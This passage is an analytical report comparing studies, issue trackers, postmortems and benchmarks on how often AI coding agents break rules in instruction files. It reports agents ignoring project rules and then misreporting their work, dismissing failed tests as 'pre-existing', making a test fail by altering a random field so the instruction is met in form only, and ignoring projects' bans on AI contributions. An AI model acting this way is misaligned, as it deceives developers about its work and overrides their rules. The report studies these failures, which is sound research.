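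The success figure is probably too high. Entire.io publishes a session's log only if the developer commits some code, so sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything are missing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero, average success would fall from 73.2 to 51.2. The users who gave up may be among the most likely to open an angry issue. About 16% of the sessions also come from Entire.io's own repository, so one company's developers are heavily represented in the dataset.

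### Production traffic at Meta

A company can avoid some of these problems by sampling its own traffic. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a random sample of about 43,000 trajectories (records of a user's messages and the agent's steps) from five weeks of use at Meta, where thousands of developers use a coding agent inside a code editor. The sample didn't depend on whether a developer had agreed to publish a log, committed the result or complained.

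A language model classified each trajectory. It flagged 15.95% of them because the agent "did not follow instructions" and 29.2% for misbehavior of any kind, including endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool correctly.

The team required its classifiers to be right at least 80% of the time when they flagged a problem. If this one only just met that standard, about 12.8% of trajectories contained a failure that it caught, and an unknown share contained one that it missed. The category includes ignored constraints, but also answers only loosely related to the request, missing details and over-long explanations. Nanda and colleagues also counted failures to follow the user's request, and don't report separate figures for rules in instruction files.

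### Commits checked rule by rule

For *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) collected 621 versions of instruction files from public repositories, along with 6,541 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and matched each commit to the version in force at the time. One language model extracted the individual instructions, and another wrote a script to test each rule that could be checked from the changed files.

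For the invented rule about four-space indentation, such a script would check the Python files in a commit and return yes or no. If five commits changed Python files and four passed, the rule's compliance rate would be 80%. Voria and colleagues calculated this rate for 2,053 rules and found an average of 59.8%. Every rule has equal weight in that average, whether the scripts checked it in one commit or a hundred, so 59.8% isn't the probability that a given commit obeys a given rule.

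Hardly any rules were followed at close to the average rate. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in only some. This is partly because each rule had few relevant commits. The median was three, and about a quarter of the rules had just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%.

But small numbers can't explain all of it. If agents had a 60% chance of following any rule on each commit, 72% of rules with three commits would have a mixed record (1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³). Among rules with at least three commits, only 12.7% had one.

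Agents may therefore follow some rules reliably and ignore others completely, but faulty scripts could produce the same pattern. One of the researchers examined 94 scripts and found that only 67 (71.3%) correctly checked the rule they were written for. The most common mistake was to treat an example as a requirement. For instance, if an instruction file illustrates a naming convention with one name, the script might require that exact name in every commit. Almost every commit would fail, and agents would appear to ignore the rule.

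If 28.7% of the 2,053 scripts were wrong and all of these returned "never", they would account for about three-quarters of the rules that agents supposedly never followed. The real effect must be smaller, because some errors inflate compliance. Most scripts pass a commit if they find nothing relevant in it, so irrelevant commits that get through the filter can count as compliant. But the scripts also examine whole files, so an agent can fail because of an old violation that it didn't introduce. Voria and colleagues couldn't work out the net effect of these errors.

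The tested rules also aren't typical. Only 13.8% of the 14,902 candidate instructions produced a result. Many of the others cover actions that leave no trace in a commit, such as running the linter or, in the invented project, running `make test`. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether agents check their work before declaring it done, which is the most common specific subject in Zarzycki's census.

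Even a correct script can't show why a commit complied or didn't. An agent may use four spaces because most Python code does, not because of the rule. If a commit breaks a rule, the harness may never have loaded the file containing it. The study is good evidence that many commits don't match the project's written rules, but it doesn't show that agents disobey 40% of the rules they receive.

### Experiments with known rules

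Researchers can remove much of this uncertainty by writing the rules and running the agents themselves. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects, each with an out-of-date instruction file. For example, an instruction might be to report progress with `print`, while all the existing code used Python's logging library. They asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature that required four or five choices like this between the file and the existing code.

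When the instruction file conflicted with the existing code, the agents followed the file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the code in 4.2%. The remaining choices matched neither. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. According to Xu and Wu, the agents favored the file because the harness delivers it as an instruction, whereas code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority.

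To test this explanation, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file saying that the code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation. The agents then followed the code, as the new sentence instructed, in 91.4% of choices.

This is strong evidence that agents don't generally disregard instruction files. But the conditions favored compliance, because each run was a single short task in a small project and the agent had to choose one convention or the other anyway. McMillan's agents had to add a comment that the task didn't need, and they left it off more than a third of the functions.

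An agent can also draw complaints by following a rule. In 20 of its 80 runs without the extra sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. A developer who had forgotten the old line might well report that the agent had ignored the project's conventions.

A second experiment shows why it is useful to also test agents without the rule. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), Claude Code followed outdated information in two of three cases. In the third, it found the right file from the bug report or the tests and didn't need the outdated line. The researchers also ran the tasks with the line removed, and in one case the agent still used the outdated folder in 20 of 80 runs because it guessed the location from the structure of the code. Someone who looked only at the results would have counted those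 runs as following the instruction.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) tested a larger set of rules on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 well-known Python projects. A language model wrote an AGENTS.md for each project from the project's existing documentation and settings, and Sharma's system turned the rules into automatic checks. An agent running GPT-5.2, guided only by the AGENTS.md, produced 201 patches (67.0%) in which the checks found no violation.

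The paper's 67.0% "constraint compliance" counts whole patches, and one violation was enough to fail a patch, so it isn't the share of rules the agent followed. The average patch had 0.62 violations, and the average task came from a project with about 70 checks, so there were roughly 0.9 violations for every 100 checks. Most checks are irrelevant to any given patch, so the violation rate per applicable rule must be higher than 0.9%, but the paper doesn't report how much higher. Some of the violations may also be false positives. Human reviewers agreed with 82.81% of a sample of violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code.

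*Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark that tested 12 models, reports results for each applicable rule. The best model followed 85.9% of these rules. The average run had between 18 and 19 applicable rules, so even that model broke about 2.6 per run. All 12 models did worse on rules that went against their usual behavior. Project owners have little reason to write down what an agent already does, so these harder rules may be more common in ordinary use, and the average score may overstate compliance there.

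### Why the figures differ

The main results so far are easier to compare as failures:

| Study | Unit | How the study finds a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Session | A language model looks for developers' objections | 0.30 constraint violations on average |
| Nanda and colleagues | Trajectory | A language model reads the record | 15.95% with a failure to follow instructions |
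| Voria and colleagues | Rule, averaged over its commits | Generated scripts check the changed files | 40.2% average noncompliance |
| Xu and Wu | Coding choice | A script examines the new code | 9.9% not matching the outdated file |
| Sharma | Final patch | Generated checks examine the patch | 33.0% with at least one violation |

The reported violation rate depends most on the unit counted. A session or a patch gives the agent many chances to break a rule, so the share with at least one violation can be high even if the agent nearly always follows each rule. In *ContextCov*, a third of patches had at least one failure, but fewer than 1% of checks failed.

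Compliance also depends on the type of rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about contributions made with AI. The agents sometimes followed policies that add a step, such as disclosing that AI helped, but no agent in any run followed those that require restraint, such as refusing the task or handing it to a person.

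A compliance rate of zero can mean that the agents never saw the rule. In runs without extra help, they opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 cases (3.5%). In most of the others, the policy probably never reached the model, so its failure to comply wouldn't count as a rule violation. The agents did no better at handing work over when the researchers gave them help, which suggests that access to the policy wasn't the only problem. But the samples for the handover rule were small, and zero compliance in nine runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 33.6%.

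Each way of finding failures misses some of them. A script can find an indentation error that the developer never noticed, but not a skipped test. A method that relies on developers' objections can find the skipped test if the developer complains about it, but will miss the indentation error if nobody minds. None of these studies measures every kind of violation, and an average of their percentages would have no clear meaning.

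### A similar share in two collections

In one comparison, the figures from public reports and session data appear unusually close. Al Hasan and Biswas found that 221 of their 547 GitHub incidents (40.4%) involved a broken constraint or instruction, and Tang and colleagues found that constraint violations made up 38.33% of their episodes. The first collection consists of harmful incidents that users chose to report and the second of ordinary sessions in which somebody objected, so the similar figures might seem to confirm each other.

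Both collections support the limited conclusion that when a user objects to what an agent did, a broken instruction is often part of the problem. It was the most common category in each. This makes it less likely that the category is prominent on GitHub only because people who like writing rules also like filing issues.

The two percentages are close partly by luck. The 38.33% combines sessions in code editors, where constraint violations made up 32.26% of episodes, with command-line sessions, where they made up 49.49%. Most of the GitHub incidents involve a few tools such as Claude Code, which developers mainly use from the command line. The 40.4% is therefore better compared with the 49.49%, which is a weaker match.

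Both collections could also overrepresent broken constraints, because they depend on users noticing a problem and objecting to it. Tang and colleagues point out that people are more likely to object in writing to a broken constraint than to a small coding error they can fix themselves.

Even perfect agreement would not establish the violation rate, because the share of errors due to broken constraints would stay the same if agents made half as many errors of every kind. Constraint violations made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions than in code editor sessions, but command-line sessions had fewer than half as many episodes per user message.

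The GitHub coders rated nearly 60% of their incidents high or critical in severity, whereas only about 8.5% of the session episodes involved any damage to code or systems. The comparison is rough because the scales differ and Al Hasan and Biswas were looking specifically for harm. Still, the difference is consistent with people mostly reporting the violations that hurt them.

### Two readings of the reports

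These studies make it less likely that violations are rare and that the complaints merely reflect the agents' popularity. At Meta, the classifier found a failure to follow instructions in about one in six trajectories, in a sample that didn't depend on complaints. Its category is too broad to give a violation rate, but genuine violations could be rare only if most of those failures were trivial or misclassified. In *Harness-IF*, even the best model broke about one in seven applicable rules.

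These counts only partly support taking the reports at face value. Agents break instructions often enough that a regular user should expect to see it. But many complaints are about instruction files, while the best evidence from real sessions is mostly about what users typed or asked for. The study of instruction files in real projects relies on scripts that were wrong more than a quarter of the time. In the experiment where agents clearly had the file and its rules were simple, they followed it nine times out of ten.

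The typical violation also differs from the typical public report. In many public reports, the agent breaks a rule and then gives a false account of its work. But only about one in six of the constraint violations that Tang and colleagues found also involved an inaccurate report by the agent.

Even if agents rarely broke rules, there would be far more violations than reports on the trackers. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. If 1% of them had included a rule violation, there would have been 130,000 such sessions in one month of one product's traffic. Claude Code's whole tracker received about 33,000 issues of every kind in 13 months.

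## Whether the problem is growing or shrinking

Complaints that coding agents have become worse tend to come in waves. There was one about Claude in August 2025, one about Codex that autumn, and a larger one about Claude Code in spring 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes users on X, GitHub and Reddit swapping anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts to work out what had changed. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), developers said that Claude increasingly failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work.

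Some of these waves followed real faults, which the companies later confirmed. But those faults lasted days or weeks, and people cite the complaints as evidence of a longer decline. Session logs are better evidence of the longer trend. In logs up to April 2026, developers objected to agents' work less and less often, but a growing share of their objections was about broken constraints.

### Why the number of complaints rises anyway

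The simplest explanation for more complaints is that people are using coding agents more. According to Nolan, Anthropic had a surge of new users in early 2026, and its annualized revenue reached $30 billion in April, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI found in 2025 that more people were using Codex and using it more often.

The same person can also start giving agents much more work. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, compiler engineer Ben Vanik (benvanik, 2026) describes running one to three sessions at a time in February 2026 and ten or more in early March. Many of them ran unsupervised for over half an hour. An agent that works alone for that long has more chances to break a rule, and nobody stops it after the first mistake.

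Instruction files grow too. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff says that they kept having to add rules and that their CLAUDE.md files had been "exploding" since mid-March. A longer file gives the agent more rules to break, so the user will see more violations even if the agent follows each rule as often as before, and may respond by adding still more rules.

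Publicity can raise the count through stimulated reporting, and so can a new model that disappoints people. Someone who expects a large improvement may post about a failure they would have tolerated a month earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and by the next day The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) had collected complaints from Hacker News that the new model was worse than what came before, along with replies from users who disagreed. The site exists to document AI's downsides, so its selection probably leans toward the complaints.

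### What happens when you divide by use

GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in order, so two dated entries are enough to estimate how fast a tracker is growing. Claude Code's tracker opened around February 2025. Issue #8549 dates from 30 September 2025, and vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates issue #42796 to 2 April 2026. The tracker gained about 1,200 entries a month in its first seven months and about 5,700 a month in the next six, nearly five times as many.

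There seems to be no public monthly count of Claude Code's users to divide these figures by. If the number of users doubled between the two periods, entries per user more than doubled. If it grew fivefold, entries per user hardly changed, and if it grew tenfold, they halved. Revenue is a poor substitute for a count of users because it covers all of Anthropic's products, but it more than tripled in just over three months at the end of the second period. A fivefold rise in users is therefore plausible, and it would account for the whole increase.

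The available user figures for Codex may include many people who never open GitHub. OpenAI says that 98% of its employees now use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, and that use by people who aren't developers has grown 137-fold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. If these new users complain somewhere else or not at all, dividing the tracker's entries by all users would make Codex look as if it were improving even if it weren't.

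Raw counts can exaggerate a deterioration, even in one person's logs. Between 30 January and 12 February 2026, Claude Code made 72 edits to files in benvanik's projects that it hadn't recently read. Between 8 and 23 March it made 5,028, about 70 times as many. But it also made about 13 times as many edits in total, so the share of edits to unread files rose a little over fivefold, from 6.2% to 33.7%, which is still a large deterioration.

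The trend also depends on whether incidents are counted per prompt or per request to the model. benvanik typed about as many prompts in March as in February, but the analysis lists 80 times as many requests. If incidents also grew 80-fold, the rate per prompt would rise about 80-fold while the rate per request stayed flat. The 80-fold increase in requests is doubtful, however, because the analysis lists 5,608 prompts but only 1,498 requests for February. Every prompt needs at least one request, so some of that month's requests must be missing.

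### Fewer objections, more of them about constraints

Session logs from many users are better suited to this question because they record use as well as complaints. Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per user message fell from February 2025 to April 2026. The fitted decline was 0.000264 episodes per message each day, or about 12 fewer episodes per 100 messages over the 15 months.

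Over the same period, violations of developers' constraints made up a growing share of the episodes, both in code editors and on the command line. The share in which the agent misreported its own work also grew, but the rise wasn't statistically significant in either setting alone. The shares involving faulty code, misdiagnosed problems and unrequested extra work all fell.

The growing share of objections that concern broken constraints is compatible with agents becoming more obedient, because developers may be objecting less often overall. Suppose developers object 10 times per 100 messages, and 30% of the objections concern broken constraints. That makes 3 constraint violations per 100 messages. If a year later they object 6 times per 100 messages and 45% of the objections concern constraints, there are 2.7 violations, so the rate has fallen by a tenth even though the share has risen by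 half. At 6 objections per 100 messages, the share would have to pass 50% before the rate was higher than at the start.

Tang and colleagues suggest that model developers may reward working code, which tests can check, more than adherence to a user's constraints, which is harder to measure. If so, agents may have improved at both, but faster at writing code. The paper doesn't give the monthly rate of constraint violations, which would show whether they became more or less common in these logs. Tang and colleagues have released their labels and session data, so someone else could calculate it.

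They also warn that the time trends are confounded with changes in the models and in the mix of editor and command-line sessions. The mix matters because command-line sessions came mostly late in the period and had 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13.2 in editors. But it can't easily explain the whole decline of 12 episodes per 100 messages, because even a complete switch from editors to the command line would have removed only about 8 if the rates within each setting had stayed the same.

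The command-line trend in constraint violations has a similar weakness, because part of the apparent rise could come from adding a new group of users. Constraint violations make up a larger share of episodes in the Entire.io logs, which start in January 2026, than in the older SpecStory logs. The editor sessions come almost entirely from SpecStory, so the rise there is more convincing.

A falling number of objections could also mean that developers are watching less closely, because someone who checks the result an hour later never sees some of the things that someone reading every edit would object to. The logs end in April 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI released the models that most developers use now.

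### The faults in Claude in August 2025

By late August 2025, developers on Reddit, X and YouTube were sharing examples of broken and contradictory output from Claude. According to The Decoder, some suspected Anthropic of throttling the service or quietly changing its models. Willison (2025) observed on 30 August that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but Anthropic had by then admitted that a botched software upgrade had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

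InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that Anthropic eventually found. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, on 31 August, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another corrupted the output of several models on one type of hardware. The third, in a compiler, affected the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Users were therefore right that quality had dropped, but Anthropic denied ever reducing it because of demand, time of day or server load.

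The timing of the complaints was informative. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the company couldn't at first distinguish early August's reports from normal variation in feedback, and that it investigated when they became more frequent and persistent later in the month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident, dates the start of one bug to 5 August and says that its impact increased from 29 August. The company's evaluations had missed what users were describing, according to passages that Willison quotes, and its privacy rules slowed the investigation.

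None of these accounts mentions broken rules. A model that produces corrupted text presumably also follows instructions less well, but Anthropic didn't publish any measurement of that. The bugs also can't explain later complaints. For example, a developer opened issue #8549, about the broken Cloudflare service, 13 days after Anthropic declared the incident resolved.

### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

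Complaints about Codex increased around the release of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, but they weren't all about the same problem. In *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says Codex was really good in preview and almost unusable once everyone had it, while others say it hangs or gets stuck.

According to Tibo's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), an OpenAI team spent a week working only on possible causes. The team tested every version of the command-line tool from 0.40 onward. It also built statistical models to see whether hour-to-hour user retention depended on the model, the version or the hardware. An improved feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the machine involved, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. OpenAI had encouraged users to send more feedback, so that number is weak evidence of whether Codex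 was getting worse.

The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. It found that some older hardware, which it then removed, performed slightly worse. A bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When an edit failed, Codex also sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could cause serious problems if interrupted halfway.

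The finding most relevant to rules concerned compaction, the summarizing of long conversations. Codex did worse the more often a session was compacted, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. More users would therefore have run into this weakness even if no update had made Codex worse. A summary can also leave out a rule the user typed earlier, although Tibo doesn't mention broken rules.

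A company's failure to find a large fault doesn't prove that none exists. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch traces another fault to a security measure that ran whenever Codex started. The measure shipped on 1 October 2025, and OpenAI published its findings 30 days later without identifying the fault. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with benchmarks, and a fix followed the next day. This fault can't explain complaints from September, and it affected how the program ran on the user's machine rather than whether the model obeyed instructions.

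### Stella Laurenzo's issue and Anthropic's postmortem

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, opened issue #42796 on Claude Code's tracker, arguing that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Within days the issue had more than 2,200 reactions and 293 comments. Unlike most complaints, it included counts, drawn from 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 session files. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Vanik, who says in his own version that the logs are his and that Claude wrote the text.

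The analysis attributes the problem to the model reasoning less before acting. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in early February, but only 2.0 by mid-March. Over the same period, the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls.

The complaint was partly about rule-following. The projects had a CLAUDE.md of more than 5,000 words. According to benvanik, Claude began to use abbreviated variable names (such as `buf` and `len`) and comments (such as "Phase 2") that the file prohibited. According to the analysis, adherence to these conventions "degraded measurably", but it gives no count of violations before or after.

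The nearest thing to a count comes from a hook, a script that stopped Claude from ending its turn if its last message contained one of more than 30 phrases. Several of the phrases broke rules in CLAUDE.md, such as a ban on dismissing a failed test as "pre-existing". The hook fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but benvanik wrote it in response to the behavior, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. A flagged phrase can also be accurate, since some bugs do predate the agent's changes. The totals are also inconsistent, as the listed categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

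Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied as bcherny that a recent change had only hidden the model's reasoning from view, and that the lack of reasoning in the saved logs had probably misled the analysis. However, benvanik had estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from another field in the logs, and that estimate had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February, before the hiding began. For that earlier fall, Cherny pointed to two changes to the reasoning itself. Opus 4.6 introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, and in early March the default effort setting went from high to medium.

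In a later comment, bcherny described five transcripts that another user had sent. That user had set effort to high, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up. Cherny thought adaptive thinking had allocated too little reasoning to those turns.

Anthropic published its postmortem on 23 April. Anthropic confirmed three harmful changes to Claude Code: the lower default effort from 4 March, the bug that kept clearing the model's earlier reasoning from 26 March, and an instruction to write shorter messages from 16 April, which lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. It had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. Here are the weekly figures from benvanik's logs, next to the dates of Anthropic's changes:

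| Week beginning (2026) | Files read per edit | Change by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 | |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Default effort lowered to medium |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug starts clearing earlier reasoning |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

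The postmortem confirms that Claude Code got worse for many users in March and April, but it doesn't explain most of the decline benvanik measured. Most of that decline came before the first of the three confirmed faults, and the third began after the logs end. The decline might instead be due to adaptive thinking, the new model that arrived with it, or a change in the kind of work benvanik was doing.

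Anthropic denied that it ever intentionally degrades its models, and it didn't directly discuss rule-following in its postmortem, although some users had raised the issue. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft whom Nolan quotes, wrote that Claude Code "ignores instructions, and repeats mistakes" even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default effort setting can't have caused that, but the bug that erased earlier reasoning could have.

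Other complaints from that spring don't fit any of the confirmed faults. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, a thread on Cursor's forum, Peter_Jaeger complained that agents often did only 20% of what he had explained in detail. Cursor has its own harness, and Anthropic says the faults didn't affect the API, through which other companies' software uses its models. Someone still replied by pointing him to Laurenzo's issue for insight. People can easily use a well-documented complaint about one product to explain trouble with another.

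### When a burst of reports is a useful alarm

A burst of complaints is most useful when something changes suddenly for many users at once. People began saying that Claude Code felt less intelligent soon after Anthropic lowered the default effort, and Anthropic's own testing hadn't shown how much they would mind. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic also missed two other faults because its staff were using different builds, the reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop.

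Anthropic thanked users who had sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific, reproducible examples. An issue that gives the version and the date the trouble began is more useful for finding a fault than hundreds of reactions, because an engineer can check what changed that day. A burst of complaints deserves more attention if it starts on a particular date and involves one version, while complaints about other products stay level.

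It is hard to tell how often such alarms are false, because companies write postmortems when they find a fault, while complaints that turn up no fault leave much less of a record. For example, Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed a fault behind the complaints about Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Those complaints did include one concrete failure, in which Claude Opus searched a test suite's output for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that had failed, but that could have happened just as easily before the release.

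The size of a burst of complaints also doesn't reliably show how large the underlying fault is. OpenAI put its best engineers on complaints that turned out to have no single large cause. Anthropic saw the reports of early August 2025 as ordinary noise, although one of the bugs had already begun.

Gradual changes are less likely than sudden ones to show up in an issue tracker. Suppose that agents break 10% of applicable rules in January and 6% in December. The rate falls steadily in between, except for two weeks in June when a bug raises it from 8% to 12%. Users will post many justified complaints in June, but few will post in December to say that the agent breaks slightly fewer rules than it did in November. Someone who follows the complaints will probably conclude that agents got worse over the year.

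Measuring the trend would require giving successive versions of an agent the same rules and tasks. OpenAI's tests of past Codex versions came close. In those tests, version 0.45 performed as well as earlier ones while using about 10% fewer tokens, but Tibo doesn't say that any of the tests checked whether Codex followed a project's rules.

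## Whether some models and tools ignore rules more than others

Even a count of complaints about broken rules wouldn't show which coding agent breaks rules most often, and total issue counts are less specific still. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* counted 14,804 issues for Claude Code, 7,988 for Gemini CLI and 3,883 for Codex, but these totals cover issues of every kind.

### Why the totals don't rank the tools

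Part of the gap comes from the trackers' different ages. Claude Code's tracker opened around February 2025, while OpenAI released Codex's command-line tool in April and Google released Gemini CLI in June. If the counts run to 12 December 2025, the study's cutoff for closed issues, Claude Code received about 1,500 issues a month, Gemini CLI 1,400 and Codex 500. Adjusting for age nearly closes the gap between Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and adjusting for the number of users as well might change the order.

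The companies also run their trackers differently. A script that closes inactive issues and invites users to open new ones can increase the number of issues without any new violation. Cursor's users mostly post on the company's forum, so a search limited to GitHub would make Cursor seem to ignore rules less often than most other agents.

Even a ranking of the tools wouldn't show which models ignore rules most often. Cursor offers models from several companies, and one of its users complained about Claude, GPT-5 and Grok Code in the same thread. Claude models also run in both Claude Code and Cursor, which deliver rules to the model differently.

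Developers also give different models different work. Suppose two models both follow a rule 85% of the time on easy tasks and 45% of the time on hard ones, which is about the spread McMillan found between two tasks with the same rule. If four-fifths of the first model's tasks are easy and four-fifths of the second's are hard, the first will follow the rule 77% of the time and the second 53%. Developers probably save their hardest tasks for the models they trust most, which could make those models seem less compliant.

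### One user's comparison

*You'll need nerves of steel to work with AI agents* (Orchid, 2026) describes more than 100 hours of work with Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model. Orchid explicitly told the agent to write a test first, run it, check that it fails, explain why, and only then fix the code. The agent would change the code immediately and then write a test that passed, so Orchid couldn't tell whether the test would have caught the bug. Orchid turned the instruction into a reusable command and revised it many times. The agent now follows it more reliably but still sometimes edits the code first. It has also made a test fail by changing a random field in the expected output, which technically follows the instruction but defeats its purpose.

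Orchid says that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Luna has all the problems in the post, and that many of them also occurred with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. This suggests that switching from Composer to Luna won't solve everything. But Orchid doesn't count failures for any model, and says their frequency varies even with the same one.

Orchid's reasons for choosing Composer also make the comparison harder. Composer is fast and has generous usage limits, while Luna is "dozens of times slower", so Orchid presumably gives Composer much more work and more chances to break a rule. The harness probably differed too, since Orchid compares a Cursor subscription with a GPT one. The more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol used up Orchid's five-hour limit after a few requests, so there is little basis for judging whether paying more would help.

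### Comparing shares of complaints

Researchers who study drug side effects also have reports without a reliable count of users. One of their methods, the reporting odds ratio, compares the makeup of the reports instead of their number. It is the odds that a report about one drug concerns a particular reaction, divided by the same odds for other drugs.

For coding agents, a hypothetical comparison might look like this:

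| | Complaints about broken rules | Other issues | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 300 | 9,700 | 0.031 |
| Tool B | 60 | 940 | 0.064 |

reporting odds ratio = (300 ÷ 9,700) ÷ (60 ÷ 940) ≈ 0.48

Tool A has five times as many complaints about broken rules as Tool B, but the odds that one of its issues is such a complaint are about half as high. Comparing odds is useful because the number of users cancels out. If Tool A's user base doubled and nothing else changed, it would have 600 complaints about rules and 19,400 other issues, and the odds would stay the same. They would also stay the same if its users became proportionally more willing to report every kind of problem.

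The ratio still depends on how many other bugs each tool has. A tool that crashes constantly can appear to follow rules well because crash reports fill its tracker. If Tool A's maker fixed half of the other bugs and the number of other issues fell to 4,850, the ratio would rise to 0.97. Tool A would seem to have lost its advantage, although its agent followed rules as often as before.

Stimulated reporting can also distort the ratio if publicity makes users more likely to report broken rules but not other bugs. In drug safety, a high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the risk to a patient.

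*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* put 159 of Claude Code's 2,343 bugs in a category called "AI Logic & Behavior", along with 43 of Gemini CLI's 329 and 183 of Codex's 1,192. The odds that a bug falls in this category are about 2.5 times as high for Codex as for Claude Code, and about 2.1 times as high for Gemini CLI. How the tools compare therefore depends on the measure used, since Claude Code has the most bugs in total but the lowest odds in this category.

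This is weak evidence that Claude Code follows rules better. Only 145 of the 385 bugs in the category came from models failing to follow explicit instructions. Others involved incorrect output, or confusion about which models a user's subscription included. Configuration and setup bugs also made up a larger share of Claude Code's total (18.7%, compared with 11.3% for Codex), which lowers the odds that a Claude Code bug falls in this category.

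The study included only closed bug reports, which could also skew the odds. If one company tends to leave complaints about the model's behavior open while another closes them, the odds will differ for that reason alone.

### Compliance in real commits

Studies that count successes as well as failures are a better basis for comparison. When Voria and colleagues checked commits against the rules in force at the time, they found these differences between agents:

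| Agent | Rules checked | Mean compliance | Median compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 1,137 | 66.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Code | 799 | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Codex | 117 | 51.2% | 100.0% |

Claude Code and Codex are almost level on the mean, but Codex ties with Copilot on the median and Claude Code comes last. The median is a crude measure here because agents either always or never followed most of the rules, so a small change in the share of rules in each group can shift it a lot.

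Voria and colleagues tested the differences using each rule's compliance rate. Copilot's lead over Claude Code was statistically significant but small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.15. This means that in a random pair of rules, one from each tool, Copilot's would be 15 percentage points more likely than Claude Code's to have the higher compliance rate.

To check that rules with very few commits weren't driving the result, the researchers repeated the tests on rules with at least three commits and then at least five. Copilot's lead over Claude Code remained significant both times. Its estimated lead over Codex grew but was no longer significant. Only 22 of Codex's rules had five or more commits, too few to tell whether Copilot and Codex differ. There was no significant difference between Claude Code and Codex in any of the tests.

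The researchers didn't control for the mix of rules, so the remaining gap doesn't establish that Copilot is better at following them. The average was 63.6% for rules about implementation details and 49.2% for rules about testing. That 14.4-point difference is about as large as the 13.8-point gap between Copilot and Claude Code. These broad categories are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since nearly all of Copilot's rules would have to be about implementation and nearly all of Claude Code's about testing. But rules also vary in difficulty within each category, and the projects differ in programming language and in the work they give their agents.

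The way the study identified agents' commits may also have affected the comparison. Some agents commit through their own bot accounts, while Claude Code appears as a co-author in the commit message. The researchers kept only commits they could attribute with high confidence, and these may be more typical of one agent's work than another's. They also compared agents rather than models, and Copilot lets users choose among models from several companies.

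### The order depends on the rule

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* gave every agent the same rules and tasks in an experiment using RepoComplianceBench, a benchmark of 106 issues from 49 open-source projects. In runs without extra help, the agents almost never opened the relevant policy file, so differences between them mostly reflect what they do by default.

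The researchers also ran the tasks with the relevant rule quoted in AGENTS.md, which the harness loads. Every column of this table except the last is for those runs. The last column is for a separate follow-up to the runs without help, in which the researchers told each agent which rule it had broken and asked it to fix its submission. It shows how often the agents then withdrew work from projects that ban contributions made with AI.

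| Agent and model | Ran the required checks | Disclosed AI help | Refused banned work | Withdrew banned work when told to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 92% | 76% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
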